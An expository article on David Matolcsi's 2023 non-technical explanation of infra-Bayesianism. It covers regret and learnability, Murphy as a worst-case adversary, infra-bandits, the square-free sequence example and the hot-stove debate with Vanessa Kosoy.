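# David Matolcsi's "A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism" (2023)

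## The post and the problem it starts from

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, two researchers in AI alignment, introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. A Bayesian agent's hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such distributions, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy described the theory as an answer to the problem of non-realizability, which is how to analyse a learning algorithm when one cannot assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

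The original series uses a lot of measure theory, and its opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), now carries a note from Kosoy and Appel advising readers not to use it as an introduction. David Matolcsi learned the theory under Kosoy in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. On 28 February 2023 he published two long pieces about the theory, a critical review and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), which contains definitions, proofs and worked examples.

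A month later, on 25 March, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize for a more accessible account of infra-Bayesianism. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), he guessed that the theory was essentially a two-player zero-sum game between an agent and an adversary, expressed in needlessly abstract mathematics. He wanted a translation into game theory that covered the main definitions and results. He entered his own three-paragraph sketch, and nobody would be paid unless someone improved on it. Readers added $980 to his $500.

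Matolcsi's entry, *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, appeared on 26 April. It mostly abridges *Performance guarantees*, leaving out the formal definitions and proofs but keeping the story about a malevolent opponent, Murphy, whose powers the agent must discover. On 9 May Wentworth announced that no entry had done exactly what he asked, and gave Matolcsi 75% of the prize pool, or about $1,110. He called the post "the best conceptual explanation I have seen to date" and the only introduction he knew that used a significantly different frame from the original, but said it didn't link the concepts to the mathematics. The post contains no mathematics, which Wentworth thought a reasonable choice. It relies on standard learning theory that Matolcsi sketches in a few paragraphs, and the case for infra-Bayesianism is hard to judge without knowing that theory.

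### Learning when the truth is among the hypotheses

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by acting. On every turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, each from a finite set. The history is the record of all turns so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action, given the history. The agent also incurs a loss on each turn, here between 0 and 1, determined by a rule it knows from the start.

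To compare whole lives the agent needs a single number. It weights later losses less, by a discount rate γ just below 1:

L(π, μ, γ) = (1 − γ) · E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …]

Here ℓₜ is the loss on turn t, and E is the average over everything that might happen when policy π is used in environment μ. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so L is a weighted average loss per turn. An agent with γ = 0.99 effectively considers about the next hundred turns, and one with γ = 0.999999 about the next million.

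Some environments are bad for everyone, so a high loss does not by itself show that a policy is poor. Learning theorists therefore measure regret, the loss that a better choice of policy would have avoided:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = L(π, μ, γ) − min L(π′, μ, γ)

The minimum is over all policies π′, including those designed specifically for μ. The agent doesn't know μ, but it has a hypothesis class, which is a set of environments it might face, and it wants low regret in all of them. The class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ goes to 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent can spend a thousand turns exploring with almost no effect on its lifetime average. For instance, if it faces a row of slot machines with fixed odds, it can play whichever has done best so far and try the others less and less often, and its regret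 will go to zero.

Bayesian updating is one way of doing this. The agent starts with a prior, a weight for each hypothesis, and after each observation multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation. Hypotheses that predicted badly lose influence. Neglecting them is safe, because if one of them were true, the misleading observations would have been unlikely. In *Performance guarantees* Matolcsi proves that this works whenever learning is possible. Suppose a countable class is learnable and the prior w gives every hypothesis some weight. Then some family of policies has a weighted average regret that goes to zero, and the policy that minimizes this average does at least as well. The regret in any single environment μ is at most the average divided by w(μ), so it goes to zero too.

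Not every class is learnable. For example, a class might contain two environments. In the first, playing *a* on the first turn sends the agent to Heaven, where the loss is always 0, and playing *b* sends it to Hell, where the loss is always 1. In the second, the actions are reversed. A policy that plays *a* first with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, however patient the agent is. Matolcsi calls an action with irrevocable consequences a trap. He acknowledges that the real world is full of traps, such as death, and that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do about them. Both theories are limited to learnable classes.

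### When it is not

All of this assumes that the agent's real environment belongs to its hypothesis class. Matolcsi gives two reasons why it will not. The world is too big for any agent to model down to the atoms. It also contains the agent, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete model of the agent that holds it. Such a model would need too much memory, and it would also lead to paradox, because an agent that could perfectly predict its own behaviour could adopt the policy of doing the opposite. Kosoy (2017) had made a related point in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, that a forecaster needs more computing power than any of the models it uses, so assuming that one of them is true means assuming that the world is simpler than the forecaster.

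A reader of Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), a later introduction to the theory, doubted that this has to matter. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. The first gives the size of the largest group of nodes that are all joined to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general. Yet a single query can tell them apart, because for a graph of n nodes with every pair joined, the first function gives n and the second gives 1. So a learner can identify a hypothesis it could never simulate. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that nobody could plausibly specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right, since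 the graph learner succeeds only because somebody gave it the two candidates in advance.

Matolcsi uses a guessing game to show how badly an agent can do when the truth lies outside its hypothesis class. The agent guesses each bit of a sequence before seeing it, with loss 0 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one. Its hypothesis class consists of all finite-state machines, which are devices with finitely many internal states that move from one state to another, possibly at random, and output bits as they go. The real sequence has a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else. It begins 1110 1110 0110.

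No finite-state machine produces this sequence. Without randomness, a machine must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on its output repeats every p steps, for some p. If q is a square-free position in the repeating part, positions q + p, q + 2p and so on would also have to hold a 1. But for any prime r that does not divide p, one of those positions is a multiple of r² and holds a 0. A machine with random steps can match the sequence for a while by luck, but its chance of matching the first t bits falls to zero as t grows.

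Any policy π₀ that learns the class can be modified to give a new policy, π₁. As long as the bits so far match the square-free sequence exactly, π₁ guesses 0 at square-free positions and 1 at the others. After the first mismatch, it follows π₀. In the real environment the bits always match, so π₁ gets every bit wrong and its average loss is 1. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and always guessing 1 would give about 0.39, because about 61% of whole numbers are square-free.

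On paper, π₁ is nevertheless a successful learner. It differs from π₀ only while the agreement lasts, and by at most 1 per turn. So in any environment μ of the class,

Reg(π₁, μ, γ) ≤ Reg(π₀, μ, γ) + (1 − γ) · [m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …]

where mₜ is the probability, according to μ, that the first t bits match the square-free sequence. Since mₜ falls to zero, so does its weighted average as γ goes to 1. If μ is a biased coin that shows 1 six times in ten, the chance of matching even the first twelve bits is about one in 2,300. A machine with a million states or so can do much better, by reproducing the first million bits exactly before it falls into a loop, and π₁ then guesses wrongly for a million turns. To an agent whose effective lifespan is a billion turns that is a thousandth of its life. The definition of learnability fixes the machine first and lets γ approach 1 afterwards, so every such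 stretch becomes negligible in the end.

A larger hypothesis class does not remove the difficulty. In *Performance guarantees*, Matolcsi starts with an agent whose hypothesis class contains only slot-machine environments, and whose policy can fail when the observations alternate. A class of finite-state machines covers alternation but not the square-free sequence, and a class that covered that sequence would leave out something else. Matolcsi also describes a trigger for the alternating sequence that tolerates some deviations, so the agent can still fail if the environment is a little noisy.

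Matolcsi admits that there is no clear reason why a real policy would contain such a clause. He claims only that low regret inside the class does not rule it out. This is a fair description of a missing guarantee, but it leaves open how often the gap would matter. Gelb gives an example in which an ordinary Bayesian learner fails without any planted flaw. The learner believes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin of unknown bias, and predicts by Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. If heads and tails in fact alternate, the forecast settles at a half, which is wrong but tolerable. If they come in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the forecast never settles. At the end of each run, it gives about two thirds to the side whose run is ending. A learner who always bets on the likelier side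 then loses roughly the first third of every run, whereas betting on the same side as last time would lose only one bet per run. This failure is still much milder than getting every bit wrong.

### The even bits

Matolcsi reports some evidence on the other side in the longer post. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The predictor considers every program that might be generating a sequence of bits and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If the data come from a computable distribution, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But if every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow a pattern that no program can produce, then none of the programs it considers can generate the whole sequence, even though the even bits are easy to predict.

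Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction gets them right too. More generally, if some computable rule predicts infinitely many of the bits and is never wrong about them, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit at those positions goes to 1. The theorem requires rescaling the raw probabilities of 0 and 1, which add up to less than 1 because some programs halt or run forever without further output. Lattimore and colleagues found a sequence in which every even bit copies the bit before it, but the probabilities given to the correct even bits don't converge to 1 without the rescaling.

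Their proof also relied on an unpublished result that other mathematicians had communicated privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of it. Their own proof instead uses a game between two players to show that the squared errors on the predictable bits have a finite sum, so the errors must converge to zero. This closes the gap. The proof also limits how slowly the predictor can learn, which the 2011 paper had left open. The limit is loose because it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped that the sum of the unsquared errors would stay below a bound set by the complexity of the rule, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some rules this sum grows without limit,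 though very slowly.

The question is harder when the even bits are noisy. Suppose each even bit is 1 with a fixed probability, say 90%, independently of everything else. In 2023 Matolcsi conjectured that the forecast for the even bits converges to 90% whatever the odd bits do. He wrote that nobody knew whether this was true, and that it was a special case of another open question in the 2011 paper. Kusum (2026) has since proved the conjecture, in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, for a variant of the predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle. Such an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs with access to the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction.

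The proof compares the predictor with an alternative that uses the 90% rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd ones. With the oracle, this alternative is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor can do worse than any of its hypotheses by only a bounded amount. Since the two differ only on the even bits, their forecasts there must converge. The argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses. Kusum says the result leaves the question open for the ordinary predictor, so Matolcsi's conjecture remains unresolved.

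These theorems suggest that a classical learner can still learn something when the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. But they cover only prediction, by a predictor that no computer can run. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that also acts would do as well, since it might keep making bad choices for the chance of a large future reward. He also thought it should be obvious that a learner can come to expect a 1 at every second position, but establishing this had taken years and a difficult proof.

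In a 2017 paper, Kosoy had approached the same puzzle by changing what counts as a hypothesis. There, a hypothesis can be a partial pattern, such as "each bit in an odd position equals the one before", represented mathematically as the convex set of all probability distributions that fit the pattern. Kosoy showed that for any countable list of such patterns (under mild technical conditions), some forecaster converges to every pattern on the list that the true distribution obeys, even if an adversary who knows the forecasts chooses everything else. The construction is a betting market, with prices set so that the gamblers who bet on the patterns together cannot make a net profit. It produces forecasts but does not provide a way to choose actions.

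## How an agent learns the laws that bind Murphy

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the partial patterns from Kosoy's 2017 paper as hypotheses and adds a rule for choosing actions. The rule comes from imprecise probability, an older field that studies uncertainty that a single probability distribution can't represent.

### Sets of probabilities

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis (Kosoy, 2024), introduces the field with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Experimenters ask people to price bets that pay $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually price red and black equally within each urn, but they offer less for both bets on the second urn. No probability explains this, because someone who thinks red has probability q in the second urn should pay 100q dollars for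 the bet on red and 100(1 − q) for the bet on black. If the two prices are equal, both must be $50, the same as for the first urn.

Uncertainty without assigned probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A credal set can represent it. For example, the set might contain all probability distributions that give red a probability between 40% and 60%. In general, a credal set is a closed convex set of distributions. The agent values each bet by its expected payoff under the distribution in the set that is worst for that bet. The worst distribution for the bet on red has 40% red, and the worst for the bet on black has 60% red, so each bet is worth $40. For the first urn, the set has only one member, and each bet is worth $50. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that this worst-case rule follows from natural axioms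 about preferences.

### Laws

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis applies the same idea to an agent's whole life. Matolcsi calls the hypothesis a law and explains it through Murphy, a malevolent deity who wants to maximize the agent's lifetime loss. Murphy knows the agent's full policy from the beginning, but he must obey the law. The agent doesn't know the law and has to learn it.

In *Performance guarantees*, a law consists of hidden states and a credal set for every combination of state and action. On each turn, the agent acts, Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set for the current state and that action, and the next state is drawn at random from this distribution. The new state determines what the agent observes. If every credal set has just one member, Murphy has no choices and the law is an ordinary environment.

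Kosoy's thesis gives an example of a law that leaves Murphy some choice. A city planner sets the timing of the traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. A law for this city fixes the expected total and lets Murphy choose the division. The planner doesn't know the total, so the hypothesis class contains one law for each possible value. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) describes another way to get laws, by merging many detailed states of the world into a few coarse ones. The agent can then ignore the detailed dynamics and still have guarantees about the detailed world.

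The loss of a policy π under a law Θ is the most that Murphy can inflict on it:

L(π, Θ, γ) = max L(π, μ, γ)

The maximum is over all environments μ that Murphy can create while obeying Θ. Regret is the excess over the best policy for that law:

Reg(π, Θ, γ) = L(π, Θ, γ) − min L(π′, Θ, γ)

This regret therefore measures the agent against a policy designed by someone who knew the law but not what Murphy would do within it. Learnability is defined as it was for environments, with this regret replacing classical regret.

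In one of Matolcsi's examples, there are three possible observations. If the agent plays X, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%. If it plays Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely. Suppose the agent plays a single turn, in which observation 1 brings a loss of 1 and the others bring no loss. After X, Murphy chooses 31%, for an expected loss of 0.31. After Y, he can make observation 1 certain, for a loss of 1, because observations 2 and 3 are still equally likely when both have a probability of zero. The best action is therefore X, and Y has a regret of 0.69. If a third action, Z, leads to observation 1 with a known probability of 30%, the agent prefers Z to X, because 0.30 is less than 0.31. A Bayesian who considered every value between 17% and 31% equally likely would choose X, with an expected loss of 0.24.

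Matolcsi and Wentworth give different reasons why the sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. Suppose the law let Murphy choose 17% or 31% but nothing in between. Matolcsi argues that also allowing 24% would not make the worst case any worse, because the expected loss at 24% is the average of the losses at 17% and 31%, which is never more than the larger of the two. In general, the worst member of a set is exactly as bad as the worst member of its convex hull (the set with all mixtures added), so the hull can replace the set. Wentworth argues that Murphy can already reach the mixtures by randomizing. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between 17% and 31%, the overall probability is 24%. The sets are also closed, meaning they include their boundaries. If the law only required a probability below 31%, Murphy could improve on any choice, so there would be no worst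 case.

### The zero-sum game

Wentworth's guess that this is a two-player zero-sum game is correct for a single known law. Kosoy agrees that choosing with a credal set has the same mathematical structure as such a game, but interprets the opponent as "just a mathematical representation of risk-aversion" towards the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities, so the agent need not believe that anyone is plotting against it.

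With many laws, the agent doesn't know which game it is playing. We can still treat this as a single larger game, in which chance first draws a law from the agent's prior and shows it only to Murphy. But solving this game does not show that the agent will learn. The agent can learn only if one policy does nearly as well under each law as a policy designed for that law alone, and sometimes no such policy exists. Ordinary environments are laws, so a pair of environments that differ in which first move leads to Heaven and which to Hell is still unlearnable. Learnability therefore has to be proved separately, and the proof must account for the possibility that Murphy behaves well for years in order to teach the agent something false.

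### Why Murphy gains nothing by lying

Matolcsi proves learnability for infra-bandits, which are like slot machines whose odds Murphy can adjust on every turn. Each action a has a fixed credal set, and Murphy picks a distribution from it after he sees the action. Let c(a) be the worst expected loss this set allows. An agent that knew the law would always play a\*, the action with the lowest c(a), and c\* is that lowest value.

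The learner in the proof doesn't know any of these numbers. It plays as a classical learner would with ordinary slot machines, favouring the action with the lowest average loss so far but continuing to try the others occasionally. Murphy cannot make the expected loss of a\* exceed c\* on any turn. The learner keeps returning to a\*, so by the law of large numbers its average loss on a\* eventually stays below c\* + ε, for any small ε. From then on, except when exploring, it chooses another action only if that action's average is at least as low. If Murphy raises the loss on that action, its average rises and the learner switches to a different one. The overall average loss therefore ends up at or below about c\*, because the extra loss from exploration becomes negligible. The discounted loss L is a weighted mixture of the plain averages up to each turn, so the same bound holds for L as γ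 goes to 1.

For example, suppose c\* is 0.31 and Murphy can do anything he likes when the agent plays b. He causes no loss on b for 690 turns, until the agent is playing it almost all the time, and then causes a loss of 1 on every turn. After 310 of these turns, the average loss for b reaches 0.31 and the agent goes back to a\*. Murphy has inflicted a total loss of 310 in 1,000 turns, the same as he could have inflicted on a\* without any deception.

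This learner never works out what the law is. Kosoy and Pathak describe one that does try to, in a setting where a law is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes Murphy can produce, and the guess starts out small, and therefore optimistic. It picks the action with the best worst case according to this guess and repeats it for a block of turns. If the average outcome of the block falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. Murphy can do much more harm than the learner expected only by revealing an option that the guess left out, and the number of times the guess is enlarged grows only with the logarithm of the block length. The learner never discovers options that Murphy never uses, but it doesn't need to.

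With blocks of a suitable length, this method has a total regret of roughly T^(2/3) after T turns. Kosoy and Pathak improve this to roughly √T with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and no learner can beat that by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that several small generalizations of the setting are NP-hard. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a much more general theory of how fast infra-Bayesian agents can learn, with somewhat looser bounds.

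In an infra-bandit, nothing that happens on one turn affects what Murphy may do on the next. Kosoy also proved that classes of laws with finitely many states are learnable if the laws are communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does. No mistake is permanent under such laws. Matolcsi states this theorem without proof.

In an appendix he proves that an infinite list of laws is learnable if, for every n, some family of policies learns the first n laws. For each γ, the agent takes the largest n for which that family's regret is below 1/n under all of the first n laws, and follows that family's policy for γ. As γ goes to 1, n grows without limit, so every law on the list is eventually among the first n, and from then on the regret under it is below 1/n.

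### A quarter of the bits

Matolcsi returns to the guessing game, in which a classical learner could get every bit of the square-free sequence wrong. The hypotheses are again finite-state machines, but each state is now labelled 0, 1 or "?". In a state labelled 0 or 1, Murphy must show that bit, and in a state labelled "?" he can show either. No machine specifies the whole square-free sequence. But a loop of four states labelled "?", "?", "?" and 0 expresses the law that every fourth bit is 0, which the square-free sequence satisfies because no multiple of four is square-free.

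The post relies on a theorem that some policy has low regret under all these laws. For machines without randomness, a simple policy works. The agent lists the machines and crosses out any that the bits contradict. On each turn, it finds the first remaining machine that specifies the current bit and guesses that value. Suppose the hundredth machine on the list is the true law. When it specifies a bit, the agent can guess wrong only by following one of the 99 machines above it, and the mistake eliminates that machine. So the agent makes at most 99 mistakes on bits that the true law specifies.

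The proof of the guarantee takes any agent with low regret on the class and considers how it would do under the fourth-bit law.

1. The best policy for this law guesses 0 on every fourth bit and is always right there. Murphy sees each guess before he chooses the bit, so he can make all the other guesses wrong. The loss is 3/4, and no policy can do better.
2. Low regret means that the agent's own loss under the law is at most 3/4 + ε, where ε goes to zero as γ goes to 1.
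3. This loss is the most that Murphy can inflict while obeying the law, and one of the things he may do is to produce the square-free sequence.
4. The agent's loss on the square-free sequence is therefore at most 3/4 + ε, so it gets at least about a quarter of the bits right.

Matolcsi argues by contradiction. Suppose the agent had the classical learner's flaw and guessed every bit wrongly as long as the sequence looked square-free. Murphy, bound only by the fourth-bit law, would produce that sequence. The agent's loss would be 1 and its regret 1/4, no matter how patient it was, which contradicts the assumption of low regret.

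Nothing in the argument is special to this sequence. If the real environment μ obeys a law Θ in the agent's class, then

L(π, μ, γ) ≤ L(π, Θ, γ) ≤ min L(π′, Θ, γ) + ε

The first inequality holds because μ is one of Murphy's options, and the second because the agent has low regret. The real environment may be far too complicated for the agent to represent, as long as it obeys some law the agent can represent. More detailed laws give better guarantees. If the class also contains the law that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, the agent must get a third of the bits right, since a third of all numbers are multiples of 4 or 9. Adding the multiples of 25 raises this to 36%. Adding more squares raises the guarantee further, but it always stays below the share of numbers that are not square-free, which is about 39%.

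The agent may still fail to learn the pattern in every fourth bit. Matolcsi says that a low-regret agent could guess 1 on every turn when it sees the square-free sequence. It would be wrong on every fourth bit, but right on 6/π², or about 61%, of all bits. One can build such an agent by taking a policy that learns the class and adding a clause to always guess 1 while the bits match the square-free sequence. If a machine without randomness forbids the sequence, it forces a mismatch by some fixed turn, after which the clause no longer applies. If it permits the sequence, it can force 1s only finitely often, because no repeating set of positions is entirely square-free. In the long run it can force only 0s, and on at most 39% of the bits. Murphy can choose the other 61% or more freely, which lets him inflict a loss of at least 0.61. He would inflict only 0.39 by triggering the clause, so adding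 it doesn't raise the agent's worst-case loss in the long run.

### Whether Murphy foresees a coin toss

In the post's account, the agent starts by guessing at random and notices that it is sometimes right, "something that wouldn't happen if Murphy was totally unconstrained". Matolcsi concludes that the agent can rule out the hypothesis that Murphy is unconstrained. Strictly speaking, no observation could contradict that hypothesis, since an unconstrained Murphy may also choose to be kind. But the agent can safely neglect it, because if Murphy can do anything, every policy has a loss of 1 and therefore zero regret.

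A reader asked whether Murphy is supposed to know how the random numbers are generated, and what would justify that assumption. In the longer post, Murphy doesn't need to know, because he chooses after the agent has acted. By then the coin has landed, and he can show the opposite bit. Kosoy and Pathak use the same order of play.

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel explain why they prefer deterministic policies. Letting an agent randomize in private assumes that it has a source of random bits that the rest of the world can never observe or influence. They instead treat any random-number generator as part of the environment, where it might be biased, insecure or missing. Their treatment of Newcomb's problem also depends on this choice. Kosoy notes that the theory can still accommodate a trustworthy coin if each way of randomizing counts as a separate action.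 Murphy then responds to the odds the agent has chosen, before the coin lands.

Matolcsi doesn't work out how this would change the guarantee, but the calculation is short. Under the fourth-bit law, an agent that guesses 0 on every fourth bit and tosses a fair coin for the rest is right on 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8 of the bits on average, whatever Murphy does. No policy can guarantee a higher average, because Murphy can also toss a fair coin for each of the free bits. A low-regret agent would therefore get at least about 62.5% right on any sequence with a 0 in every fourth place. An agent that always guessed 1 on the square-free sequence would get only 60.8% right, so its regret under the fourth-bit law would be at least 0.017, however close γ was to 1. A low-regret agent could behave this way only if Murphy sees each guess before he chooses the bit.

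## How much the guarantees are worth

Matolcsi writes that he is "only moderately satisfied" with the guarantee of a quarter of the bits. He would have liked to prove that the agent gets the fourth bits right, but that is false. Kosoy doesn't think this would have been a more natural goal, because what matters is how well the agent does overall. In a comment on the post, Kosoy added that an agent could have a reason to miss the fourth bits, since a wrong guess there might make other bits easier to predict. If the next three bits were all 0 whenever the agent missed a fourth bit, an agent that knew this would do well to miss the fourth bit and get the next three right. Such a world obeys the fourth-bit law, so no theorem about that law can require correct guesses on the fourth bits.

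The square-free sequence, however, is the same whatever the agent guesses, so the agent gains nothing by missing bits. The guarantee allows these misses because it compares the agent's result only with the worst outcome the law allows.

### The hot stove

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi illustrates this slack with a story. An agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It assumes that an evil deity controls everything else, so it expects rain and a stubbed toe. When the rain stops, it suspects the deity is luring it to the stove and keeps away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together benefit it more than a burn would hurt it, so they can't be a lure. The agent knows no law that explains its luck and has no plan for this situation, so it might as well celebrate by touching the stove.

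Kosoy gives an example in the comments. On every turn the agent sees either p, which carries no loss, or q, which carries a loss of 1. Action a adds no loss, and action b adds 0.1. The agent knows no law, so Murphy can show p or q on any turn. If the agent always plays a, Murphy always shows q, for a loss of 1 per turn. A second policy plays a except on the turn after a p, when it plays b. Showing this agent a p would add a loss of 0.1 on the next turn but spare it a loss of 1, so Murphy still always shows q. The agent never plays b and again loses 1 per turn. Both policies have zero regret. But if the real world shows p on every turn, the second policy plays b on every turn after the first and loses 0.1 each time.

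There is a limit to how wasteful such a policy can be. If each p triggered twenty turns of b, Murphy would gain 2 for the 1 he gave up, and the policy would have positive regret.

A more detailed law also helps if it accounts for enough of the luck. Suppose the world shows q at square-free positions and p at all others, and the policy contains a clause to play b for as long as this pattern holds. Its loss is then about 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.71. Under the law that every fourth observation is p, Murphy can inflict a loss of 0.75 without triggering the clause, so the clause doesn't increase the agent's regret. Under the law that every fourth and every ninth observation is p, he can inflict only 0.67 without triggering the clause, which is less than the 0.71 he gets by triggering it. The policy of a low-regret agent with this law in its class therefore can't contain the clause. Matolcsi grants that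 his story is unfair to an agent with a law this close to the facts.

Matolcsi suspects that laws this close would have to be infeasibly detailed. The square-free example shows how quickly the detail can grow. The law about fourths and ninths takes a loop of 36 states and rules out a mistake that loses 0.1 per turn. To rule out a mistake that loses 0.01 by the same method, the law must leave less than 1% of the turns unexplained. It then has to cover the squares of all the primes up to 17, which takes a loop of about 260 billion states.

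### A cap on average loss

A law about averages would be much simpler to state. The best proposal Matolcsi had heard was a class of laws, with many different values of c, saying that the stove always burns and that everything else causes an average loss of at most c per turn. An agent with such laws could explain its good luck by a low value of c. Murphy could then inflict an average loss of only c per turn away from the stove, so he would gain by luring the agent to it.

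Matolcsi objects that an average must be taken over some period. The law could specify one, for example by requiring at least 35 good observations in every 100 turns. But in a world with one good observation, then one bad, two good, two bad, three good, three bad, and so on, half of all observations are good, yet the runs of bad ones eventually outlast any fixed period. Every law of this kind is false in that world, so the agent still has its original problem. Averaging over an infinite life doesn't help either, because Murphy could make the agent's whole effective lifespan bad and postpone the good turns until afterwards.

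The other candidate is the discounted average over the agent's life, but a law that caps it has to mention γ, and learnability requires the hypothesis to stay fixed while γ goes to 1. Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a law under which the stove burns the agent at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. For γ = 0.999999, that is 500,000 burns in an effective lifespan of a million turns. Testing the law wastes half the agent's life if the law is false, and ignoring it means missing the gold if it is true. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the number of burns grows with the lifespan. If the number were fixed at 10,000, the test would take a negligible share of the agent's life as the lifespan grows.

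The example shows that some laws that mention γ are unlearnable, but not that the caps are. If the stove always burns, never touching it is the best policy under every cap, so a class containing only these laws poses no difficulty. The repair would still need a new definition of learnability that lets hypotheses change with γ but excludes laws like the one about gold.

### Exploration, priors and robust policies

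Kosoy first replied that the agent in the story is exploring, as any learner must, and that calling the object a hot stove makes the behaviour look wrong in advance. People who played with chemicals may once have looked just as foolish, but their work led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring. It had burned its hand many times, and a change in the weather should not cancel the lesson. He seems right about this, because a low-regret learner spends a vanishing share of its turns exploring, whereas the policy in Kosoy's own example can play b on almost every turn.

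Kosoy then agreed that low regret doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. A typical learner picks a law that is plausible given the evidence and follows a good policy for that law, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law recommended it. This is a reasonable expectation about real algorithms, but a defender of classical learning could make the same reply about the guesser that gets every bit of the square-free sequence wrong. Infra-Bayesianism exists because its founders wanted a proof rather than an expectation. The infra-Bayesian guarantee still has the advantage of limiting the damage.

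Kosoy also looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the stove. A policy is "robustly optimal" for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when a little noise disturbs the law. In the example, noise would force Murphy to show p now and then. Playing b afterwards would lose 0.1 each time, so only the policy of always playing a is robustly optimal. Kosoy proposed that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true law.

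Kosoy soon withdrew this proposal. A world can obey several laws at once, some more detailed than others, and in general no policy is optimal for all of them. One could instead require a policy to be robustly optimal for some more detailed version of a true law, but this would again allow playing b. Total ignorance is compatible with a law under which, after a p, playing b brings another p and playing a brings q. Under that law, playing b is well worth the loss of 0.1.

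A law that observations never depend on actions would exclude such cases. But expressing it requires limiting what Murphy can see, and Kosoy guessed that it would work only if the agent could also randomize without Murphy's knowledge. That would damage the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior never fully learns that the stove always burns, because touching it might always turn out to help in some way.

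Choosing the single best policy for a given prior doesn't solve the problem either. Matolcsi imagines an agent whose observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises a long run of good observations if the agent keeps taking an action that is bad for it until a certain turn. The promise fails, and a new message names a later turn. An infra-Bayesian agent might reason that if Murphy were free to compose messages, he would have done something worse, so the law must force him to send this one and keep the promise. With a contrived prior, the agent obeys for a substantial part of its life. A classical Bayesian can fall for the same trick. Matolcsi thinks a prior that favours simple hypotheses might protect both.

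Kosoy finds it natural to assume that some tractable prior is rich enough for the detail that laws would need. A version of Solomonoff's prior with bounded computation almost qualifies, and fails only because of unproved hardness assumptions related to P ≠ NP. Kosoy also points to deep learning, where simple algorithms do well in many domains, presumably for some mathematical reason. An agent might also represent hypotheses symbolically and reason about them without simulating them. The success of deep learning is some evidence that rich hypotheses can be tractable, but it doesn't show that any trained system has low regret against Murphy.

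### Internal and external results

Wentworth had asked for the theory's main results, and Matolcsi wrote in the post that he didn't know of many major ones. Kosoy replied with a link to a summary and said it was unfair to claim that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension of the theory, had produced none, since the original article contains theorems.

Matolcsi then distinguished internal results from external ones, using complex analysis as his example. Cauchy's integral formula is internal because it is a theorem about objects the field itself introduced. The field became widely studied because it also helped with questions people already had, such as the area under the bell curve and the distribution of prime numbers. He accepted that internal results have to come first, but thought people overestimated how many external ones infra-Bayesianism had. For example, a group of young researchers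 once asked him whether it was feasible yet to combine competing scientific theories in a single infra-Bayesian model. He did count the work on Newcomb's problem as external, because someone who has never heard of the theory can still ask how an agent might learn to take only one box.

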